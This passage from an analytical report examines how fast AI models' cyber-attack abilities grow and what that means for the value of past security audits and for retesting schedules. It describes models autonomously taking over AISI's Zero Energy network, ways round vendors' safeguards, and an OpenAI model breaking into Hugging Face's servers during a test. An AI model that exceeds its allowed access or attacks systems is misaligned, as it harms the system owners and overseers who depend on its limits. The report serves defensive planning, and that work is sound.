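However, the time a task takes a person is an inexact guide to how hard it is for a model. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that people find hard. If the 20-hour attack could be as hard for the model as a typical task of 10 to 40 hours, the wait could be 11 to 20 months. If the doubling time could also be anywhere from 3.5 to 8 months, the range widens to 8 to 35 months. Even if the product's owner knew the general pace quite well, they could only narrow the date to a window of more than two years.

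A horizon is an average over many tasks, so it hides the differences between them. A single attack may depend on one skill that models are unusually good or bad at. A small gain in that skill could be enough to make the whole attack work, as in the 32-step calculation.

The testers also chose the 80% success rate, and an attacker may need much less. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, in only 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, an attacker with ten tries would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. If an attacker can fail without being detected, the model becomes dangerous well before its 80% horizon reaches the length of the attack.

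Companies also release models at intervals, while the fitted curve is continuous, so an ability that is on trend can appear weeks early or months late. Sometimes abilities improve without an announced release. No model had completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, until a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The model's name had not changed, so an owner who timed audits by public announcements would have had no reason to run one.

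### Whether the pace itself is rising

A forecast that assumes a constant doubling time will underestimate future capabilities if progress is speeding up. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether progress at Anthropic is speeding up, using internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capabilities index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

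That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the data in other reasonable ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judged the pace to be about twice the old one, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

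If growth in cyber horizons sped up by the same factor, the 16-month wait in the example above would shrink to about 8 months at double the pace, 12 months at 1.3 times and 5 months at three times. This is only an illustration, because METR did not measure cyber ability separately. The finding applies to what METR calls well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Exploit development may resemble these tasks, since an exploit either works or doesn't, which makes the skill easy to train.

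METR also looked for the cause of the acceleration and "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). This matters because an unusually large increase in compute could have produced a one-off jump. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

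These findings bear on the question that AISI left open. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos Preview with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate, because their scores keep rising at the faster pace. Public models alone could support the single-jump reading, he says. For general capability at one company, a faster trend therefore now looks more likely than an isolated jump. Public cyber test results are more uneven, with modest gains from Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 and a large one from GPT-6 Astra.

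Even a doubled pace may not be a stable basis for a forecast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate:

- Capability depends on both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
- Finding better methods takes both research labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
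- Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so the increase in labour may by now have to be about tenfold.

Cotra considers the tenfold figure very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. On this account, AI has to keep becoming more helpful to researchers just to maintain the new pace of progress. Progress would slow if that help stopped growing, and could speed up a great deal if it grew faster than the problems got harder, but the 4.7-month curve doesn't account for either possibility.

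Outsiders also lack the data that would help them most. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would score, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A developer may therefore be able to foresee a jump some time before its customers can, and has a commercial reason not to tell them.

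### The dispute over text-prediction scores

A model's pretraining loss, its error at predicting text in the first stage of training, might give early warning of a capability jump. Researchers often express this loss as perplexity. Developers can measure it before the later stages of training begin, well before release. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki wanted to use it in safety standards under which developers would agree not to pass certain limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Publishing loss figures for successive models could also help outsiders forecast jumps.

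Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, and quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than counting computing power. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, a gain that perplexity would reflect but a count of the computing power used would miss.

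Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Some of the figures in Kaplan's post, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, show how much this leaves out:

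| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A lower loss means that a model predicts text better. The loss did not change between GPT-4o and o1, but the capability score rose by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of all the models but scored below o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. A forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, and AISI's faster cyber trend began in that same period.

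Kaplan's other two objections are to setting a limit on loss. Developers could shift the figure by changing how they train or test a model, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The first objection also matters for forecasting, because each company measures loss with its own code. Outsiders can therefore compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their values.

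The gap is serious for security because building an exploit means writing code, running it and correcting mistakes over many steps, and reinforcement learning can improve these skills a great deal. A sharp fall in loss would still be a useful warning that a stronger model was coming, but cyber capability could also jump while the loss curve stayed flat.

### How earlier expectations turned out

Several expectations about AI progress are specific enough to check, although none was a formal forecast of the probability of a particular cyber attack by a particular date. Later models improved faster than METR's original seven-month doubling time implied. AISI's eight-month figure was out of date three months after it was calculated, and its replacement figure held only until Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI had also expected Zero Energy to hold out for much longer than it did.

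Expectations about the overall pace of AI progress were no more accurate. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either. METR's central estimate of the actual speed-up was 1.9 times.

These forecasts all underestimated the speed of progress. If the forecasters had simply been imprecise, some would probably have overestimated it. This list is biased towards misses, because surprises attract more comment than forecasts that come true, and the forecasts are not fully independent, because several drew on the same METR and AISI data. Even so, an owner who uses a published doubling time should probably assume that capability will grow faster than it implies.

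Broader expectations have been more accurate. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-powered attacks could be only months away. The rise in attacks that the NCSC has seen since September is consistent with that warning. After OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Barry wrote in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already led Epoch AI to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack.

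The agencies' warning and Epoch AI's expectation were both easier to get right than a specific date. The warning covered any AI-powered attack over an unspecified number of months, and the expectation concerned what existing models could already do. An owner could reasonably have brought the next audit forward in response to either, but could not have used them to choose the week.

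## What a past software audit still guarantees when attackers have a stronger model

An owner who can't tell when the next large gain in model capability will come has to decide how far to trust the last audit until then. Some of an audit's benefits last for years, but the rest depend on attackers being no better equipped than the auditors were, and a new model can suddenly change that.

### What a clean report shows

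A clean audit report shows that the testers, with the tools, time and scope they had, found nothing beyond what they listed. That stays true whatever happens later. But owners usually want to know whether anyone can get in, and an audit helps answer that only if future attackers search in roughly the way the testers did.

Even very thorough human tests have such limits. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs simulated attacks on other organisations. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes one that took about three months, after the agency had agreed the broad details with the target, a critical infrastructure organisation. A 2023 assessment of a large federal organisation took about eight months, including three of technical collaboration. CISA says the team started by imitating a sophisticated state-backed attacker, using known techniques. A real attacker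 has no end date and can also use techniques that aren't yet known.

A clean audit report can lose value even if the code stays the same, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of containing an ordinary flaw, the kind auditors' tools usually find, and a separate 50% chance of containing a subtle one. The audit would catch the ordinary flaw 80% of the time and the subtle one 5% of the time. Suppose it finds nothing.

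| | Before the audit | After a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the program contains an ordinary flaw | 50% | 17% |
| Chance that it contains a subtle flaw | 50% | 49% |
| Chance that it contains at least one of the two | 75% | 57% |

If attackers can find only ordinary flaws, there is a 17% chance that they have a way in after the audit. Once they get a model that also finds subtle flaws, the chance rises to 57%. The audit still helps, since the chance would be 75% without it, but most of the reassurance it gave the owner is gone. If the auditors had had a 60% chance of catching the subtle flaw, attackers with the stronger model would have a 40% chance of having a way in.

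The numbers are invented, but they show that what matters most to an owner is the chance that the old audit would have caught the flaws a newer model can find. Nobody publishes that figure for a particular audit. Echo's comparison, in which three models agreed on only one potential issue out of 121, suggests it can be low.

### Which results last

When auditors report a weakness and the owner removes it, the benefit doesn't depend on who attacks next. The recommendations in CISA's report include eliminating default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity from users with special privileges. Even a stronger model can't log in with a default password that no longer exists, or break into a service that the owner switched off because nobody used it. Such fixes last until someone undoes them, for instance by restoring a machine from an old copy.

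Improvements to a design also last, but some become less effective against a stronger model. Closing a route entirely doesn't have this problem, but many good designs instead add barriers between an attacker and the thing worth stealing, so that an attack takes more steps. On the assumptions of the 32-step calculation, ten extra steps cut the success rate by about 65% for a model with 90% reliability per step, but by only about 10% for a model with 99% reliability. The barriers still give defenders more chances to notice an intruder, but they stop fewer attacks on their own.

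Once attackers have a stronger model than the auditors had, the auditors' failure to find another way in is no longer a good reason to believe that nobody else can find one. That conclusion was never certain, but it was reasonable while attackers and auditors had similar tools and attackers had less time for each target. A valid mathematical proof is a partial exception because what it proves remains true however strong the attackers' model is, though the model can still find a flaw in something the proof doesn't cover.

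### Code that experts had reviewed for decades

Audited code can seem secure for decades before someone finds a flaw in it. Carlini and colleagues found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Its developers have audited the code systematically since 1996. The flaw was introduced about three years after the audits began and was still there in 2026.

How strongly long survival suggests safety depends on how good the searchers were. If each year of review had a 10% chance of catching the OpenBSD flaw, it would have lasted 27 years only about 6% of the time. With a 2% chance each year, it would have lasted that long 58% of the time. The many reviews were therefore probably never likely to catch it. This doesn't show that OpenBSD's reviewers were careless, because the flaws that survive for decades are mostly the ones that are hard to find. The reviewers may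 have removed hundreds of easier flaws in the same period.

The case is also weaker evidence for a leap in ability than its fame suggests, since the older Opus 4.6 later reproduced the flaw. Part of the change by 2026 may have been that someone could afford to search the whole system a thousand times. The effect is the same for an owner with an old report, because a search that was too expensive in 2020 can be cheap now.

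### What the rules on testing require

Many organisations test when a rule requires it. The best-known rule is PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard for businesses that handle card data. Version 4.0, published in 2022, requires a penetration test at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change, as well as scans for known vulnerabilities at least every three months. If a penetration test reveals an exploitable weakness, the business must fix it and repeat the test.

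A better attack tool doesn't count as a significant change. The standard's examples all concern the business's own systems, such as new equipment, a major software upgrade, a different route for card data or a new supplier. Testers must consider the threats and vulnerabilities of the past 12 months when they plan a test, so a new model can affect how they carry out the next test, but it doesn't make that test due sooner. A shop that passed in January and changed nothing would comply until the following January, even if a model released in February could break into its systems.

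The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, is more flexible. It requires yearly tests of the systems that support important functions, and larger firms must also undergo a simulated attack based on current threats at least every three years. Supervisors can ask for these simulated attacks more often based on a firm's risk profile and circumstances. They could presumably treat a large gain in attackers' abilities as a reason to do so, but the law doesn't require this. Under both sets of rules, firms may test sooner than required, but the required intervals were set when attackers' tools improved more slowly.

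### The Zero Energy test

AISI's test on its Zero Energy range, published on 1 December 2026, comes closest to trying out the argument about audits directly. In AISI's earlier ranges, the builders had planted a route for models to find, so a model that found it didn't disprove anyone's belief that the network was safe. In Zero Energy they planted none, so they were in much the same position as an owner whose experts have found no way in.

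The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's NCSC helped review its security architecture. The builders also drew up a threat model, an account of what attackers might want and how they might try to get it. The network had separate areas for corporate work, management and research, and its machines had automated protection.

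AISI gave each model access to the network but no login. Each model's only goal was to take administrative control of the research area, with no internet access and no human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate on this range is above 76%. A twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, which explains the headlines about a five-hour break-in, but the medians are a better guide. The success counts don't show whether either Astra model is more reliable, but the newer one needed less than 40% as much time and money.

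The models carried out what AISI called "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired tools as they went. Constantin (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. This matters for audits because many penetration tests, like CISA's in 2023, begin from techniques that attackers already use. A defence that holds against every known technique may still fail against an attacker that can work out a new one.

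OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the fictional company had hired auditors in the summer who relied on GPT-5.6 Sol with AISI's set-up, the auditors would have reported that they could not reach the research area. In November, with the network unchanged, GPT-6.2 Astra would have reached it every time for less than the price of a day's consultancy.

### How far the result carries over to audits

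Most of the caveats about Zero Energy concern whether a similar attack would work on a real company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The range had automated defences but no security team to notice and respond to an intrusion. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines had only the security updates available before September 2026. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a small network has fewer ways in but is also easier to navigate.

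A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start of the test than AISI intended. They had no login, but AISI says they in effect began as an attacker who already has a foothold inside. The test therefore can't show that the models would have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range. The error is also a small example of how people can make mistakes when building a system, even if experts have reviewed its design and the design is sound.

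These caveats matter less for the comparison between models, because GPT-5.6 Sol apparently faced the same error, missing updates and lack of defenders, and it failed. So the caveats can't easily explain why the Astra models succeeded, unless only the newer models noticed and used the extra access. Even then, the newer models would have been better at finding a mistake that the builders had missed, which is much of what an owner pays auditors to do.

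The comparison has its own weaknesses. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so an auditor with a larger budget might not have given the network a clean report. The range records only success or failure, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have come close. All three models also came from a single developer. Until AISI tests other companies' models on Zero Energy, as it expects to, we can't tell whether a model already available in the summer, such as Claude Mythos 5, would have found a way in.

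The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network with a threat model and a reviewed security design. The largest gap is that neither the abstract nor Zorz, Constantin or Thesis9 mentions a human penetration test. Unlike a design review, which assesses the plan, a penetration test involves trying to break in, and a good human team might have got into Zero Energy within a week. Some coverage compared the model's five hours with the five months people spent building the range. As Thesis9 observes, the building time doesn't show how human attackers would compare with the models.

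The test is good evidence that a clean result from one model can become worthless when the next model arrives, but much weaker evidence about clean results from skilled human testers. AISI could test this by having a human team attack the next range for a fixed number of weeks, fixing whatever the team finds, and then running the models.

The result also bears on whether GPT-6 Astra deserves its Critical rating, given that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can build working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI says its results support the rating, and they fit the second criterion. They are consistent with Irregular's finding because the simulated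 network, with one protection switched off and a mistake in its set-up, was hardened but not fully hardened. An owner whose network is set up more carefully than Zero Energy has some reason to hope it would resist attack better. But AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better scaffolds, bigger budgets or human guidance could all improve on it.

### From possible to likely

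An expired audit leads to harm only if an attacker can use the new ability and targets the software's owner. At first, few attackers can get the strongest models in the form AISI tested. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards for risky security requests. According to Thesis9, a more permissive version is available only to approved security users through the Daybreak programme, and OpenAI still monitors their use.

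OpenAI places further limits on accounts it judges to be higher-risk. It says that GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of security requests from these users, and that its monitoring covers more of their past activity. Roughly one request in twelve got past the model's safeguards in OpenAI's tests, but one forbidden answer is far from a complete attack. A median run on Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra more than 15 hours and 73 million tokens. Someone who tried that with the public version would need the model to keep helping throughout, and a refusal or an alert at any point could end the attempt.

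Restrictions like these mainly delay attackers' access. They don't stop anyone who steals an approved user's account, and attackers already buy access from illegal resellers. The restrictions also stop helping once an open model is equally capable.

### How long before open models catch up

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that delay by comparing open models with older closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. It counts the months between the release of an open model and the release of the closed model with roughly the same results. The gap was 4 to 7 months. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, it had been 6 to 10 months.

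The range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, the open model GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the second comparison because it covers few networks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2, trailing by five months on the short tasks and falling below Sonnet 4.5 on the simulated network The Last Ones. Sonnet 4.5 had come out seven months before V4-Pro and was not among the strongest models even then.

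Open models were also much cheaper. A full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who can make many attempts may prefer a weaker model at about a seventieth of the price. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of open models.

With this estimate we can work out how often attackers would get ahead of an owner who audits at fixed intervals. Suppose that a new closed model comes out at a random point between two audits, that an open model matches it some months later, and that the next audit uses a model as strong as the new one. The open model then arrives before the audit with a probability of

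(months between audits − months of delay) ÷ months between audits

| Delay before an open model catches up | Yearly audits | Audits every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 17% | 72% |
| 7 months | 42% | 81% |
| 4 months | 67% | 89% |

A yearly audit would usually have come in time with a delay of 10 months, the long end of the 2025 estimate, but it usually comes too late with a delay of four months. These figures are somewhat optimistic because owners also need time to fix what an audit finds. But they also assume that attackers use an open model as soon as it appears, and many are slower.

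The estimate may not hold for the models that matter most here. AISI says it doesn't predict whether open models will match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do so after the same delay, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview was due between August and November 2026, and one of GPT-6.2 Astra will be due between mid-March and mid-June 2027. AISI made its comparison before the first of those periods began, so it doesn't show whether open models kept pace. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated open models, because it didn't try to get the best performance from each one.

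### Attacks seen so far

Evidence from real attacks is less dramatic than the test results. Since September, the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks on organisations in several sectors.

The attackers were using automated frameworks that let a model carry out an attack with little supervision. Security teams had originally built them to test their own defences. One was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Yet the weaknesses were all familiar, and according to Martin, the NCSC found that the tools didn't let the attackers do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. The agency thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

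These findings support the view that basic security matters more than the date of the last audit. However, the NCSC can only describe attacks that somebody noticed, and it says current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. A careful attacker with a zero-day would be much less likely to show up in its figures. There is also one real case of a model using unknown flaws against a company, although no criminal was involved. Fortune (2026) reported in July that an OpenAI model had used exposed credentials and zero-days to get into Hugging Face's servers during a test.

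Although the weaknesses are old, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says the danger lies in the scale at which attackers can now find and exploit them. The NCSC says the frameworks are cheap to run, work faster than people and search exhaustively. For example, it says an attacker can now take minutes to find a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

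A company's risk can rise a great deal simply because attackers can examine more targets. Suppose 50,000 companies each have a weakness that takes some patience to find, and human attackers have time to examine 100 companies a year. Each company then has a 0.2% chance of being examined that year. If automated attackers can examine 10,000, the chance is 20%, even with the same weakness and no new attack knowledge. Attackers don't choose targets at random, so the actual change will vary by company, and small firms that were once not worth a skilled person's time may see the largest increase.

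Attacks on familiar weaknesses have risen, and according to Martin, the senior NCSC technologist Dave Chismon expects the rise to continue because attackers can automate more easily than defenders. An attack either works or doesn't, which gives a model a clear signal to learn from, and a failed attempt usually has little consequence for the attacker. Defenders have no such signal, and a mistaken fix can take down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each important step. These are good reasons to expect more attacks, but not necessarily attacks that use newly discovered flaws.

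The growth in scale also undermines owners' past decisions to accept risks, which they may not think to recheck. Auditors often report weaknesses that the owner leaves unfixed because an attack seems unlikely. Those decisions relied on an estimate of how many attackers would make the effort, and that estimate can be badly out of date even if the auditors missed nothing. This is a good reason to accept the NCSC's view, reported by fromIT, that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier probably need revising. An owner can review a list of accepted risks in a few days, without a new audit or access to a frontier model.

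## Repeating software security tests as models improve

An audit shows what its testers could find with the tools they had at the time, so the natural response to an old audit is to test again. How much this helps depends on when the owner repeats the test and whether the tester has improved since the last test.

### Three schedules for retesting

An owner can retest at fixed intervals, whenever the code changes, or whenever a stronger model appears. The payment-card standard PCI DSS combines the first two. Fixed intervals are easy to budget for, and testing after each change catches new mistakes early, but neither schedule is tied to when attackers get new tools. Only retesting when a stronger model appears directly addresses the argument for continuous evaluation, because it repeats the search when the old result becomes outdated.

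A simple model shows how much protection fixed intervals give. Suppose that jumps in ability arrive at random and independently, twice a year on average. This rate is an assumption. The public record of 2026 contains two large gains in exploit development, which is far too few to establish a rate. The chance of at least one jump between two tests *t* years apart is then

1 − e^(−2*t*)

The table gives this chance for three intervals, along with the share of time an owner would rely on a test older than the latest jump.

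| Time between tests | Chance of at least one jump before the next test | Share of time the latest test is older than the latest jump |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 86% | 57% |
| Three months | 39% | 21% |
| One month | 15% | 8% |

If jumps came only once a year on average, the chances in the middle column would fall to 63%, 22% and 8%.

An owner who retested two weeks after every jump would be relying on an outdated test about 7% of the time. That is slightly better than monthly testing, and it takes an average of two tests a year instead of twelve. But the owner would have to recognise a jump when it happened, and many new versions add little capability. They would also need access to the new model, which developers may at first give only to selected partners.

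The figures for fixed intervals apply only when each test uses the best model available. Monthly tests with the same old model give much less protection than the table implies.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, explains in *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) that it runs its large scans periodically because a full scan of a complex project can take hours (the longest took just over 14). For checking individual code changes, it recommends smaller and cheaper tools. Cloudflare also designed its scaffold so that engineers can swap in whichever model is currently best, which makes it easier to retest when a new one comes out.

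### Why the tester has to improve

FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Much of that testing is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of randomly generated files and checks for crashes. Yet Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed. An attacker could use it to crash the program, but the team thought a working exploit would be hard to build and did not consider the flaw critical.

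More frequent fuzzing would probably not have helped, since fuzzers had already missed the flaw for years. Anthropic's search took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000 and also found other important vulnerabilities. But this case doesn't show that an older model would have missed the flaw, because the comparison is between a model and fuzzers and people.

The value of repeating a test also depends on the kind of tool. A conventional scanner that applies fixed rules gives the same results on unchanged code, so rerunning it adds nothing until someone updates the rules. A language model's answers vary from run to run. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had Claude models examine ten small programs, with five identical runs for each configuration. The models reported 161 distinct findings that were not on a reference list, and 80 of them appeared in only one of the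 five runs. Of the 158 findings that matched the list, 134 appeared in all five.

The extra reports included false alarms and at least one flaw that was probably real, so some of the repeats may have been worthwhile. But a model can miss the same flaws every time. According to Snyk (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 missed every listed flaw of one common type in all five runs on the largest program. Snyk sells the scanner that produced the reference list, so the study measures agreement with that product rather than accuracy.

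Cloudflare found that a single run of its early system caught only about half the bugs that several runs would catch, and mostly the simpler ones. A few repeats with the same model are therefore best treated as part of one thorough test, and they don't replace a later test with a better model.

A better scaffold can also improve the tester. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, gave four models better instructions and more information about the structure of a program. A score weighted towards serious flaws rose by between 20% and 86% for the three cheaper models, but by 2% for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four. An owner who uses a cheap model may gain a lot from a better scaffold, while one who already uses a frontier model may have to wait for the next model for a large improvement.

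### Three models on the same code

Three models agreed on one of 121 potential issues in a comparison Echo published in November 2026. IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), which carries Echo's press release, names the models as Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model GLM-5.3. The 121 issues remained after filtering 446 raw findings. Another 20 of them came from two models each, and the other 100 (83% of the total) came from only one.

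Echo sells a product that runs several models, so this result suits its business. Smith (2026) reports in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* that each model ran only once per project, so some of the disagreement could be ordinary variation between runs of a single model.

In principle, chance could explain all of it. Suppose one model searched code containing 290 flaws three times, with an independent 16.5% chance of finding each flaw on each run. On average, it would find 100 flaws in only one run, 20 in two runs and one in all three, almost exactly Echo's result. So we can't tell from the counts alone whether the models have different abilities.

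The explanation only works if single runs are very inconsistent. In this example, two runs would overlap by just 9%, meaning that 9% of the flaws found by either run were found by both. Galea Curmi and Wilde measured the actual overlap by running 24 combinations of models and supporting software twice each on a production program whose vulnerabilities were not public. Two runs of the same combination overlapped by between 35% and 83%. Even at 35%, on the same simple assumptions, about 41% of the flaws found across three runs of one model would be found by only one run, compared with Echo's 83%.

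This suggests that the models do find different flaws, but caution is needed because runs probably vary more when a model chooses where to look. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, an automatic first scan chose the files. Echo's models may have had more freedom, since its researcher told Smith that GLM-5.3 never opened the code containing one of the flaws.

Some of the 121 issues are also false alarms, and two models are probably less likely to report the same false alarm than the same real flaw. The models rated 55 issues high or critical, and Echo tried to exploit each one. It confirmed 31 at high severity, found that 11 did less damage than claimed, and could not exploit the other 13. GLM-5.3, one of the tested models, wrote the exploits.

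Echo could have answered much of this by running each model three times. The original runs cost about $303 for Mythos 5.1, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3, so two more runs of each would have cost about $710 in total.

Galea Curmi and Wilde's own results also support using several models. They confirmed 265 distinct flaws, and no combination found more than 60.4% of them in its two runs. Only 14.3% of the flaws were found by just one model, but this isn't comparable with Echo's 83%, because a second model is much more likely to find the same flaw when more models search for it. An owner who always retests with the latest model from one company may therefore keep missing flaws that another company's model would find, even if the other model is weaker overall.

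### What companies say about their own testing

The claim about a year's penetration testing in under three weeks comes from Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), which does not explain how the firm measured this. The guide says hundreds of the firm's engineers had been assessing the models, so the three weeks may have involved a great deal of human work. It also announces a new service for customers.

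Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the firm scanned more than 130 products in a month and found 75 vulnerabilities, compared with 5 to 10 in a normal month. At the normal rate, finding 75 would take 7.5 to 15 months, which roughly fits the claim of a year's work. About 30% of the models' reports were false alarms, and the firm spent a lot of time building its scaffold.

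These results come from an early sweep with much stronger tools, which could find flaws that had built up over years. Later sweeps of the same code would probably find fewer, as happened with curl, so we can't tell from the company's figures how much regular retesting would find. Cloudflare offers a little more evidence. It says its repeat runs keep finding new bugs, but it doesn't report how quickly the number falls.

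The data-protection company Rubrik rebuilt its code review process after Mythos Preview flagged a large number of potential issues, according to SC Media's *Rubrik rebuilds code review pipeline after AI model finds numerous security flaws* (2026). It did this instead of adding human reviewers. Rubrik says the new process reduced the raw findings to a much shorter list of priorities, but it gave no numbers. It also chose not to automate all of the repair work.

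Running a frontier model continuously can be expensive. The security firm Tenable spent more than 500 hours testing Mythos Preview, and Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* estimates that continuous scanning with it could cost up to $500,000 per employee per year, based on about $41,700 of use in one month. A limited scan can cost far less, as Echo's $303 search did, so an owner who can't afford to scan everything continuously could still search the most important code whenever a stronger model appears.

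All of these statements come from the companies themselves, several of which sell security products. None of the companies compared a retest using a new model with an equally expensive retest using the old one.

### Checking and repairing what the tests find

Someone has to check the vulnerabilities that a retest reports. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. A larger sample gave less favorable results. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source vulnerabilities that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. A team that trusted the model's ratings would have prioritized many less serious flaws.

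Repairs were slower still. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers by then, and it knew of fixes for 75. A fix took two weeks on average. Some maintainers asked the company to slow its reports because they needed more time. Anthropic noted that many reports were recent and that it was probably missing some fixes, since maintainers don't always announce them.

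By November, the maintainers had had much more time. The table combines the fixes in May, which Openwall (2026) quotes from Anthropic's dashboard, with the later totals from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck is a security firm that tracks Anthropic's public ledger of findings in open-source software.

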